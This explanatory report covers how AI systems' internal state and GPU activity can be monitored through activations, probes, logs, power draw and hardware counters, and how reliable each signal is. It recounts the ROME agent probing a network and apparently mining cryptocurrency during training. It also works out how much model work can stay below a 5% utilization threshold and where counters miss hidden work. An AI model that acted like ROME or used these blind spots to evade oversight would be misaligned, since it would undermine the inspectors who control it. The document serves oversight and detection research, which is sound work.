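# Monitoring AI systems for anomalous internal state: what signals are available and how reliable they are

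## What is an AI system's internal state, and where can it be observed?

Monitoring an AI system for anomalous internal state means using measurements to judge whether something inside the system has departed from its normal condition. The internal state is everything inside the system that determines its next behaviour: the numbers that make up the model, the values it computes while producing an answer, the text it has already processed, its stored notes, its settings and the programs running around it. Customers cannot access most of this, and developers can access it but cannot interpret it directly because it includes billions of unlabelled numbers. Both therefore infer the state from signals such as power draw, network logs, the wording of answers or the values inside the model.

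The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops held by the US standards agency NIST, lists a lack of direct visibility into models among the main gaps.

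### The parts of a deployed model

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which makes predictions or generates content, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with components such as a user interface or content filters. The distinction matters for monitoring because a system can change substantially while its models stay the same.

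A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each run of its computation, called a forward pass, the model takes the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats them as fixed after deployment, which is true of most products until the next update. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points to an exception called SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data and training on that data permanently changes its weights. An inspector of such a system cannot assume that the weights are the same as they were last week.

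Activations are the values that the network computes from one particular input. The small model in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) has about 1.5 billion weights in 28 layers, and the layers pass along a running list of 1,536 numbers for each token. Each part of a layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The list that leaves the last layer determines the next-token probabilities. Recording the list after every layer gives 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers per token, or about 43 million for a text of 1,000 tokens, not counting the intermediate values inside the layers.

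Most activations disappear when the forward pass ends, but servers cache some of them to avoid recomputing the whole conversation for every new token. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, explains that a later request can reuse this work only if its prompt begins with exactly the same content as the earlier one. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the cache on the servers behind Anthropic's Claude models drops a prompt after a period of inactivity to make room for others. An idle conversation can therefore lose part of its state. Normally this causes only a delay, because the server can recompute the lost values from the text.

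Stored memory lasts longer. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of agent software, lists it as a standard component alongside planning and tool use, and describes it as a structured record that carries observations from one step to the next. Codex also shortens conversations that grow too long. Bolin describes how it replaces the history with a smaller list of items, including an encrypted block that preserves the model's understanding of what came before. The user's machine then holds part of the system's state in a form the user cannot read.

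Sampling settings control how software picks a token from the probabilities. Temperature sets how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software should always pick the top one. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values for that total. Many products also have an effort setting, which affects how long the model reasons before it answers.

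The surrounding software turns a model into an agent. *SIA* (2026) calls this software the scaffold or harness and includes in it the system prompt (fixed instructions placed before every request) and the code that carries out tool calls. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command to run on the computer. The software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user sees a reply. Any program started this way is part of the system's internal state while it runs.

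### Four meanings of "anomalous"

An anomaly is an observation that is improbable given the record of normal behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. People use the word for at least four situations, which leave different traces.

One kind of anomaly is a fault in hardware or software. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a hardware error that reaches a running program can have no effect, silently produce a wrong result, or make the program crash or hang. Users notice only crashes and hangs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines the silent case as an incorrect result without any indication from the hardware, so monitoring can't rely on error messages to detect it. The size of a disturbance also doesn't show how long it will last. When *TrainSDC* (2026) injected faults into language models during training, errors in the attention mechanism's query and key values, which determine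 which earlier tokens count, did more persistent damage, while errors in other components caused larger but shorter-lived jumps in the model's training error.

Software faults can be just as hard to notice. In August 2025 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, and some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. A compiler bug that surfaced the same week sometimes excluded the most likely token. Whether it did so depended on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Both faults appeared as scattered errors in the output of servers that otherwise kept working.

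The model a user gets can also change while every component still works. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some users had persistently worse answers while others noticed nothing. This kind of change appears as a difference between groups of answers and can rarely be detected from a single reply.

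An AI system can become less capable without any change to its weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that this had happened to it. Anthropic found three causes: a lower default effort setting, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, and a new instruction to write briefly, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the weights had stayed the same, so checking the weight files would not have revealed the problem.

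A system's internal computation can also be unusual on a single input, even when its hardware, weights and settings are all in order. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) describes an experiment by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who trained small classifiers, called probes, to decode simple statements from a model's activations, such as "Greg is a nurse". They then tampered with the model's behaviour through prompt injection (misleading instructions placed in the input) and backdoors (hidden triggers built in during training). The decoded statements were more faithful to the input than the model's own answers were. Someone reading only the answer would have seen a fluent but false statement, because the evidence against it was in the activations, which disappear within moments unless somebody records them.

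Finally, unauthorised activity can show up in a system's effects on its surroundings. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of violations from servers that were training an agent called ROME. Some of the traffic probed the internal network and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, neither of which was part of the task. There had been no sign of a problem in the training curves. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder until they matched the firewall's timestamps against the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

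The team's first guess was reasonable, because a burst of strange traffic fits a fault, a break-in or a misbehaving agent about equally well. They needed another signal to tell which it was.

### The signals, from the outside in

The table lists the main signals, beginning with those furthest from the model's computation. The host is whoever runs the machines, often a cloud company. An outside inspector is an organisation like AISI, whose access depends on what the developer or host agrees to share.

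| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw and hardware counters | Electricity used; how busy the processor and its memory are | Host; developer on its own machines; inspector with access to the site or its records | Continuously while the machine runs |
| Process and network logs | Which programs ran, which files they opened, which addresses they contacted | Host and whoever operates the agent; the user, if the agent runs on the user's machine | As each event happens, though explaining it may take much longer |
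| Outputs and log-probabilities | The text produced, and the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token | Text: anyone with access to the conversation. Log-probabilities: developer; user and inspector only if the service returns them | At once for one answer; after many answers for a gradual shift |
| Activations | Values computed inside the network on one input | Whoever runs the weights, which for a downloadable model can be anyone; inspector by agreement | During the forward pass, before the token appears |
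| Chain of thought | The reasoning text written before an answer or action | Developer; user often only in summary; inspector by agreement | Before the action, if someone or something reads it in time |
| Self-report | The model's answer to a question about its own state | Anyone who can put the question | Only when someone asks |

Power readings, memory use and logs are telemetry, measurements that a running system emits automatically. Collecting them continuously takes few resources, but they reflect the model's computation only indirectly. For example, a processor with a program loaded can draw well above its lowest power while showing almost no activity, a condition known as execution-idle. Ordinary health checks can also miss faults. Sisodia notes that fragmented memory on a graphics processor can make a server drop occasional requests while still passing every check.

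Activations are the closest of these signals to the computation and the hardest to get. A probe usually reduces them to a single score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages the activations after one layer over the last eight tokens of the prompt, standardises the average to get *x*, and computes *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples. The score changes only when *x* moves along the direction *w*, so a shift at right angles to *w* leaves it unchanged, however large the shift. A normal score is therefore evidence of little beyond the one property the probe was trained to detect.

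How much of the chain of thought a person can see depends on their role. In Bolin's account, the user's software receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that only the server can decrypt. The developer and the user may therefore be judging the same agent on quite different texts.

Training shapes a model's self-reports, as it does its other outputs. Sisodia describes work by Damani and colleagues at MIT, who had a model state its confidence *q* in each answer and gave it a reward of *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correctness, widened the gap on unfamiliar material. A statement such as "I am 90% sure" can therefore be much more reliable from one model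 than from another.

Operators already combine some of these signals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside conventional security and network monitoring. Their tests of new models indicate that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

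The signals available also depend on when someone looks. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. An investigator can still use a network log months later, even if nobody read it at the time, as happened with ROME's log after a shorter delay. Activations can be examined later only if someone saved them or can run the same model on the same input again.

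### How to score a monitor

Most monitors turn a signal into a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Suppose a monitor scores 100 cases between 0 and 1, of which 10 are anomalous and 90 are normal. With the threshold at 0.7, it flags 8 of the anomalies and 9 of the normal cases. Its detection rate, the share of anomalies it flags, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of normal cases it flags, is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch a ninth anomaly but also flag 18 more normal cases, raising the rates to 90% and 30%. Even at 0.7, 9 of the 17 alarms are false, and that proportion grows as anomalies become rarer.

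Researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one anomalous and one normal case; if the anomaly has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the low false-positive rates an operator can tolerate, so AUROC is a poor guide to how many alarms to expect on a given day.

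Outside a worked example, the true number of anomalies is usually unknown. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and revised it several times to reduce false positives. It then ran the monitor on cheating attempts that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss some attempts.

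### Why every judgement needs a baseline

The example also relied on an unstated baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which a monitor compares each new observation. Without a baseline, a reading of 300 watts or a log-probability of −4 can't show that anything has changed.

The baseline for a language model has to be a range because, as Rao and colleagues point out, the same input can produce different outputs. One odd answer therefore proves little. Anthropic had difficulty distinguishing early complaints from the usual variation in user feedback in 2025, and again in 2026 with Claude Code.

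What counts as a departure also depends on the time scale. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) distinguishes an outlier, which is a single input unlike the system's training data, from drift, which is a shift in the whole distribution of inputs. A detector can learn from normal data alone, which helps when nobody has examples of the anomaly, but it may then flag new, harmless inputs that a sound system would handle correctly. A company that launches its service in another country would see many such inputs in the first week.

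A baseline can also contain a fault. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and engineers added a workaround. The workaround also hid a deeper bug, which became apparent only after they removed the workaround in August 2025. Any record of normal behaviour from the months in between came from a system that already contained the bug.

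## Is a machine that reports no activity really idle?

Most large AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, and operators usually judge whether a GPU is busy from a single percentage called GPU utilization. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026), a design for sharing university machines, counts a machine as idle when this figure stays below 5% for half an hour. Someone checking that a shelved model was not running would probably start with the same figure. But it can be much too high or much too low, and even a correct reading of zero doesn't show whether a model is loaded and ready to work.

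### What the utilization counter measures

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines GPU utilization as the percentage of a sample period during which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, such as one that multiplies two matrices. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. A second figure gives the share of that period in which anything was reading or writing the GPU's memory. Both figures measure time, so neither shows how much of the chip was working or how much data moved.

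A GPU contains many separate computing units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs); its A100 has 108. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, ran an endless loop on different numbers of SMs and found that a job using only one, less than 1% of the chip, could still show 100% utilization. They then measured SM activity directly on a university cluster of 319 GPUs in autumn 2024 and found that half of the jobs kept less than 5% of SM capacity busy on average.

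A reading of 100% doesn't show that a job is making progress, either. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on 16 GPUs that froze for three hours, seven steps before its end. One GPU had run out of data early and was waiting to save the model, while the other fifteen were waiting for it to help combine their results. Those fifteen read 100% the whole time because the code that waits for a message is also a kernel.

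Power was more informative in that case. Each GPU drew about 190 W, compared with 940–1,040 W when computing and 135 W when idle. But GPUs in a healthy run also draw about 190 W each while the run saves a checkpoint, so the team needed another signal to tell the two apart. In a healthy save, only the GPU writing the file drops to 0% utilization, and work resumes within about two minutes.

A machine can report no activity while it is working. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard figure is sampled and reported as a whole number, so a brief burst of work can fall between samples or be rounded down to zero. The half-hour rule above relies on one reading a minute. If each reading covers at most the preceding second, thirty readings cover at most 30 of the 1,800 seconds, and an agent that wakes on a schedule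 could do a good deal of work between them.

A GPU that is only copying data can also report no activity. Copying needs no kernel, so it doesn't count as utilization under NVIDIA's definition, although Sheinberg and colleagues describe the figure as including it. The counter can also be faulty. NVIDIA's notes for its virtual-GPU software include a workaround for a problem that made some idle GPUs appear busy.

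### Finer counters

Newer interfaces expose more useful measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a guide to its data-centre monitoring tool, SM activity is the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all the SMs. If one SM out of 108 ran constantly, the reading would be about 1%. Memory activity is the share of clock cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory, and in practice it peaks at about 80%. Other counters record traffic over PCIe, which connects the GPU to the rest of the computer, and NVLink, which connects GPUs to one another.

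These counters track a GPU's power use much better than the standard percentage. Wassermann and colleagues compared them over four weeks on 52 machines with four H100 GPUs each. The correlation with power was 0.79 for the standard percentage and 0.95 for SM utilization.

Compute counters alone are still not enough to tell whether a language model is idle. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled several models on an H100 while they generated text in small batches. The main matrix multiplications used about 8% of the chip's computing throughput and about 64% of its memory bandwidth. To produce the next token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with each one. A GPU generating text at full speed could therefore look nearly idle on a monitor that records only arithmetic throughput.

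The finer counters can also show zero when the GPU is active. A GPU can't always collect every counter at once, so the monitoring software alternates between groups of them, and NVIDIA warns that this produces zeros at high sampling rates. When someone pauses collection to use another tool, the software returns blanks for every GPU it manages. A script could treat those blanks as zeros and record the unmeasured period as idle.

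### A loaded GPU is never fully at rest

A GPU with no program loaded is in deep idle, its lowest-power state. When a program loads, the GPU raises its clock speed and normally keeps it high, even if the program does nothing. This produces the execution-idle condition described earlier.

Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured how much the power draw of three GPU models rose when an otherwise inactive program opened a connection to them. It rose from 71.8 to 121.7 W on an H100, from 53.7 to 80.0 W on an A100, and from 35.6 to 102.1 W on an L40S, whose core clock also jumped from 210 to 2,520 MHz. Filling the memory then changed power by less than 1 W, across allocations of up to 40 to 72 GB depending on the GPU. Memory chips refresh all their rows whether or not the rows hold anything useful. Power can therefore show that a program is present, but not whether it holds a 15 GB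 language model or an empty block of memory.

The effect extends beyond NVIDIA's products. *Tandem* (2026) reports that a phone with its screen off drew 0.25 W normally and 0.76 W with a model loaded on its AI chip. The chip stayed at its top clock speed with zero utilization, even while the phone was suspended.

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, measured how often this happens in real use. They took readings once a second from 756 GPUs of six types on a university cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. A GPU counted as execution-idle when it had a program loaded and met all of these conditions for at least five seconds in a row:

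- every available measure of computing and memory activity stayed below 5%;
- every available measure of communication over PCIe and NVLink stayed below 1 GB/s.

In jobs lasting at least two hours, execution-idle periods, when a program is loaded but inactive, accounted for 19.7% of the time a program was loaded (19.17% in the paper's more detailed breakdown) and 10.7% of the energy. On one L40S GPU, power stayed at around 110 W during pauses of about ten seconds and fell to around 35 W only when the program ended.

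The pauses were mostly short, with a median of 9 seconds, but one in a hundred lasted 836 seconds or more. Lei and colleagues extended a pause to 2,048 seconds, or 34 minutes, to see whether a GPU would eventually power down by itself. Power and clock speed were still high at the end. The team suspects that manufacturers keep the clocks up so that work can resume quickly.

How much execution-idle time is normal depends on the job. GPUs answering live requests spent 61% of their loaded time in this state, compared with 12–13% for GPUs that were training models or processing fixed batches of inputs. The team also replayed five records of commercial request traffic through a language model on L40S GPUs, this time counting every gap between requests, and the share ranged from 14% to 76%. A chat service with few users at night would look much the same as a model left loaded and forgotten. A useful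 baseline therefore has to come from the same kind of service.

Lei and colleagues looked for causes in the ten seconds before each pause. Heavy PCIe traffic preceded 48% of pauses, which suggests that the GPU was waiting for data from the rest of the computer. Heavy network traffic preceded 17% and heavy NVLink traffic 2%. In the remaining 33%, a burst of computation stopped, as happens when a request is finished and no other has arrived. These are correlations, because the researchers could not inspect the users' code and inferred likely causes from clusters of similar readings.

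The study has other limits that matter more for monitoring than for finding wasted energy, its original purpose. Readings taken once a second smooth over shorter bursts. Some GPU types lack certain counters, and the rule ignores missing counters, so it is less strict on those machines. Changing the minimum length of a pause from five seconds to one raises the share of time counted as pauses to 23.77%, and changing it to ten lowers the share to 15.6%. Most importantly, the rule defines "almost no activity" by thresholds that were convenient for energy accounting, and nobody tested it against work that was meant to go unnoticed.

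### Stalled work and hidden work on the same GPU

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) came closer to such a test in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, also using L40S GPUs. For five minutes each, they recorded an idle GPU, a training load, and several simulated attack loads, including one meant to resemble cryptocurrency mining. The table compares their readings with those from the other two studies.

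| State of the L40S | Study | Power | Core clock | Reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program loaded | Vadari | 35.6 W | 210 MHz | 0% |
| Reserved, no user program | Benda and colleagues | 44.6 W | 0–1,755 MHz | 0% |
| Stand-in miner | Benda and colleagues | 87.2 W | 2,422 MHz on average | 0% |
| Program loaded, no work | Vadari | 102.1 W | 2,520 MHz | 0% |
| Real job during a pause | Lei and colleagues | about 110 W | not given | near 0% |
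| Training load | Benda and colleagues | 348.9 W | 1,478 MHz on average | 99.7% |

If the power readings are taken at face value, the paused job drew about 23 W more than the miner. An alarm set at 100 W would have flagged the legitimate job and missed the miner. The clock readings are just as hard to interpret. The training load ran at a much lower clock speed than a loaded but idle program, probably because training had reached the card's power limit.

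Benda and colleagues report 0% SM utilization for the miner and attribute it to mining code that evades the counters. But they read the figure through NVIDIA's basic interface with an ordinary user's privileges, so it appears to be the standard time-based percentage. NVIDIA's definition of that percentage counts any running kernel, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. They also say the miner used the same matrix-multiplication kernel as the training load, which showed 99.7% utilization.

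A simpler explanation is that the stand-in miner had loaded its program but was running little or nothing. Its power and clock speed were close to what Vadari recorded for an L40S in that state, and its temperature rose only 5.4 °C above idle. The paper doesn't report how many multiplications the miner completed, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

Another of the stand-in attacks raises similar doubts. It was supposed to copy a 1 GB block out of the GPU repeatedly, but the recorded traffic averaged 603 KB/s. At that rate, about 180 MB would have left the GPU in five minutes, less than a fifth of one copy. Power was 33.6 W and the core clock 210 MHz, almost exactly Vadari's readings for a card with no program loaded. Either the traffic counter missed nearly everything or the copying wasn't running as intended. The legitimate bursty inference load also read 0%, possibly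 because of ordinary rounding, since it paused for 40 milliseconds between short calculations.

The two sites also differ in ways that could account for the 23 W gap. Benda and colleagues list a power limit of 350 W for the card, while Lei and colleagues list 400 W. Individual cards of the same model also vary. Vadari found one A100 that drew 80 W with a program loaded but no work running, and another that drew about 105 W. The comparison therefore can't establish that a miner draws less than a stalled job.

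Of Vadari's two A100s, one drew 80 W with no work and the other drew 105 W. A hidden task that added 10 W to the first card would bring it to 90 W, still less than the second draws with no work. A stalled legitimate job can therefore draw more power than hidden work, and a single power threshold for a whole fleet can't reliably separate the two. Comparing each card with its own past readings avoids much of the problem. In Vadari's controlled tests, power on an inactive H100 with a program loaded varied by less than 0.2 W around its average, so even a small extra load would stand out.

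### How much work fits under a 5% threshold?

A threshold such as 5% sets a detection floor, an amount of work below which a monitor will see nothing unusual. For a language model the floor is easy to estimate, because generating text depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. When a model serves one conversation, each forward pass reads essentially all its weights once and produces one token. If *f* is the permitted fraction of memory bandwidth, *B* the full bandwidth and *M* the size of the weights, then

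tokens per second ≈ *f* × *B* / *M*.

An H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second, and five per cent of that is about 168 GB per second. A model with 8 billion weights stored in two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so in principle the GPU could read the whole model about ten times a second and produce about ten tokens a second. That is roughly 860,000 tokens a day, all under the threshold.

Measured speeds agree with this estimate. Siavashi and colleagues timed Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 5.50 milliseconds per token on a version of the H100 with slightly faster memory. That is about 182 tokens per second at full speed, or 9 if the GPU works only 5% of the time. The limit on SM activity would take effect at around the same rate, since text generation occupies most of the SMs while it runs.

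A GPU can produce more tokens below the threshold when it handles several conversations at once, because one reading of the weights serves all of them. With 32 conversations, the same model needed 1.52 milliseconds per token, which would allow about 33 tokens per second in total at 5%. Smaller models can also produce more below the threshold. By the formula, a model with 1.5 billion weights could produce about 56 tokens per second, while one that takes up 62 GB could produce fewer than three.

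The communication limit does not lower this floor. A token of text is only a few bytes, so even a fast conversation uses far less than 1 GB/s. The limit also allows large transfers, since a 16 GB file sent at just under 1 GB/s takes little more than 16 seconds.

Power draw could reveal some of the work a GPU does while its counters report no activity. Suppose, for illustration, that generating text adds 300 W to what an H100 draws with a model loaded and no work. The real figure would depend on the model and the number of conversations. Working 5% of the time would then add 15 W on average. This rise would be obvious when compared with that card's own record, but it could easily be lost when compared with a fleet-wide average, because machines running the same type of GPU differed by about 23 W in Vadari's measurements.

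### When is it reasonable to call a processor idle?

The evidence that a machine is idle is strongest for deep idle, where several readings must agree. The host's records should show no program attached to the GPU and no model in its memory. The core clock should be at its resting speed, and power draw should match earlier readings from the same card with nothing loaded. The more detailed counters for computing, memory and communication should stay at zero for the whole period, with no missing values or long gaps between readings.

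Low power and clock readings can't replace the list of programs. Lei and colleagues tried saving energy by using software to lower the clock speeds whenever a job paused. On an L40S with a model loaded, lowering the core clock cut power from 105 to 61 W, and lowering the memory clock as well cut it to 35 W, the same as in deep idle. The model stayed loaded and could still answer, although the slowest 5% of requests took at least 6.03 seconds, up from 2.31. On a machine that saves power this way, a reading of 35 W is weak evidence of whether a model is loaded.

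The baseline also has to come from a GPU that was running no other jobs. Benda and colleagues had to discard earlier "idle" recordings because other people's jobs were sharing the GPU and pushed its reported utilization to 99%. They solved this by reserving the whole GPU.

All these readings, including power, normally reach the inspector through software on the machine being inspected. An inspector who has reason to distrust that software can check it with a separate meter on the power supply. A high reading can contradict a claim that nothing is loaded, but identifying the kind of work behind it is harder.

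When a GPU has a model loaded, counters near zero can establish at most an upper limit on its rate of work. An operator with an H100 and a 16 GB model could reasonably write "below about ten tokens per second for a single conversation, between 14:00 and 15:00". To lower that limit, the operator would need a threshold below 5% or a record of the requests the model served.

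## What can power and hardware counters reveal about the work being done?

When a GPU is clearly busy, its power draw and counters can often show whether it is training a model, running a trained one (inference), or doing something unrelated, such as rendering video. The readings differ because these jobs use the hardware in different ways and with different timing.

### Why training looks different from inference

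Inference consists of forward passes. A training step follows the forward pass with a backward pass and an optimizer update. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. In the optimizer update, the GPU uses the gradients to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Training on a text therefore takes about three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it.

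Training takes about three times as much work per token as inference, but a power meter can't measure this ratio directly because it doesn't count tokens. A GPU running inference on three times as much text does about the same amount of work as one that is training. The balance between computing and memory traffic doesn't reliably identify training either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them this balance was within the range for training, so they also looked at how the readings change over time.

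Training has a characteristic pattern of memory use. The GPU has to store gradients and usually some running averages for the optimizer as well as the weights, so memory use climbs in the first steps and then levels off. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much memory use changed in the first 30 seconds and how long it took to level off.

Large training jobs also have a steady rhythm. Thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data, pause to combine their gradients, and start the next step together. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds during the pause. A job on 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports measurements of this pattern from eight machines training a model with 70 billion weights. Power traced a square wave, dropping at regular intervals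 on all eight machines.

During inference, the server adds and removes users' requests at every forward pass, so the amount of work changes irregularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that this spreads the fluctuations in power over a wide band of frequencies, whereas training concentrates them around a single frequency.

When several GPUs train a model together, they also exchange regular bursts of traffic as they collect pieces of the model and share out gradients. Rahman and Tajdari write that their classifier learned to recognise this traffic on NVLink. But NVLink traffic isn't among the counters they list, so the classifier probably detected it through its effects on power and utilization.

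### Classifying work from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine standard counters once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the data-centre B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, including physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They report 162 distinct workloads, although their table of categories adds up to 149.

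They calculated 166 quantities from each 30-second window of readings, such as average power and how strongly the power pattern repeated. A random forest, in this case a set of 400 decision trees, then classified the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and the trees then vote on the classification. One tree might test whether the power pattern repeated every ten seconds, and then whether memory use had risen.

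The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows that contained training and had a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which would produce many false alarms wherever covert training is rare. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. The test never split one run's windows between the training and test data, but other runs of the same program could still appear in the training data. When the researchers withheld each ordinary workload entirely from the training data, accuracy averaged 97.6%, so the classifier wasn't just recognising programs from its training data. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

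Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU model were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs, while those trained on one data-centre model were consistently more than 90% accurate on another. The consumer cards had 6 to 32 GB of memory and the data-centre cards 40 to 192 GB, so the same program can produce very different readings on the two. Training on a mixture of hardware largely solved the problem. When classifiers were trained on eight of the nine GPU models and tested on the one left out, accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and above 99% for the other.

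Rahman and Tajdari consider the weak transfer irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could collect data from many GPUs. That works for hardware similar to GPUs the regulator has already measured. But they tested only NVIDIA GPUs released since 2020, in machines with at most eight GPUs, so we can't assume the classifier would work on Google's or Huawei's chips without new data.

### Measuring power from outside the machine

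All these results assume that the operator hasn't altered the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) address cases where an inspector can't trust the computer or its GPU. They infer activity from the timing of calculations and the behaviour of memory, without relying on the GPU's own reports.

Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler check. They plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with those the GPU reported. On ordinary workloads, wall power rose by 0.97 W for every watt the GPU reported, so the GPU's figure was accurate on average. Individual readings typically differed from the fitted line by 38 W, partly because the plug also measured the rest of the computer. Such a plug could therefore expose only large false readings from the GPU.

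In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a much faster sensor, a probe clamped around the cables supplying one H200 GPU, to record the magnetic field produced by the current. An inspector could own and run such a probe without relying on any readings from the operator.

| | Built-in counters | External current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
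| Signals | Nine | One |
| Readings per second | One from each counter | 10 million |
| Who controls the readings | Operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | Inspector |
| Hardware tested | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Task | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

The two accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which sensor is better. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and tested the classifier on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. They also report a macro-F1 of 0.955, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives all three types of work equal weight, so the high accuracy was not just due to the large number of training recordings.

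The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Its speed depends mainly on memory, so the processor is less busy than during the forward and backward passes before it, and power briefly dips. Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a much slower probe than the one used might be enough. Accuracy was still 94.6% with about 38,000 readings per second.

Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete update, which would not always happen in practice. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that steps at Meta took about 20 seconds on average, so a five-second recording of such a job could easily miss the update. The inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the token-by-token writing of replies, which stresses the hardware differently. The probe also can't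 measure steady current, so it could not replace an ordinary power meter for detecting execution-idle.

A meter on a building's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on each GPU. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Two readings a second were enough. Their method tracks the rhythm of power use as it speeds up and slows down, because one overheated GPU can delay all the others.

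Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. The simulated jobs had 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, whereas a 20-second step repeats only 0.05 times a second. Shorter cycles within the step might still be visible. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the meter detects a regular schedule, and that other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

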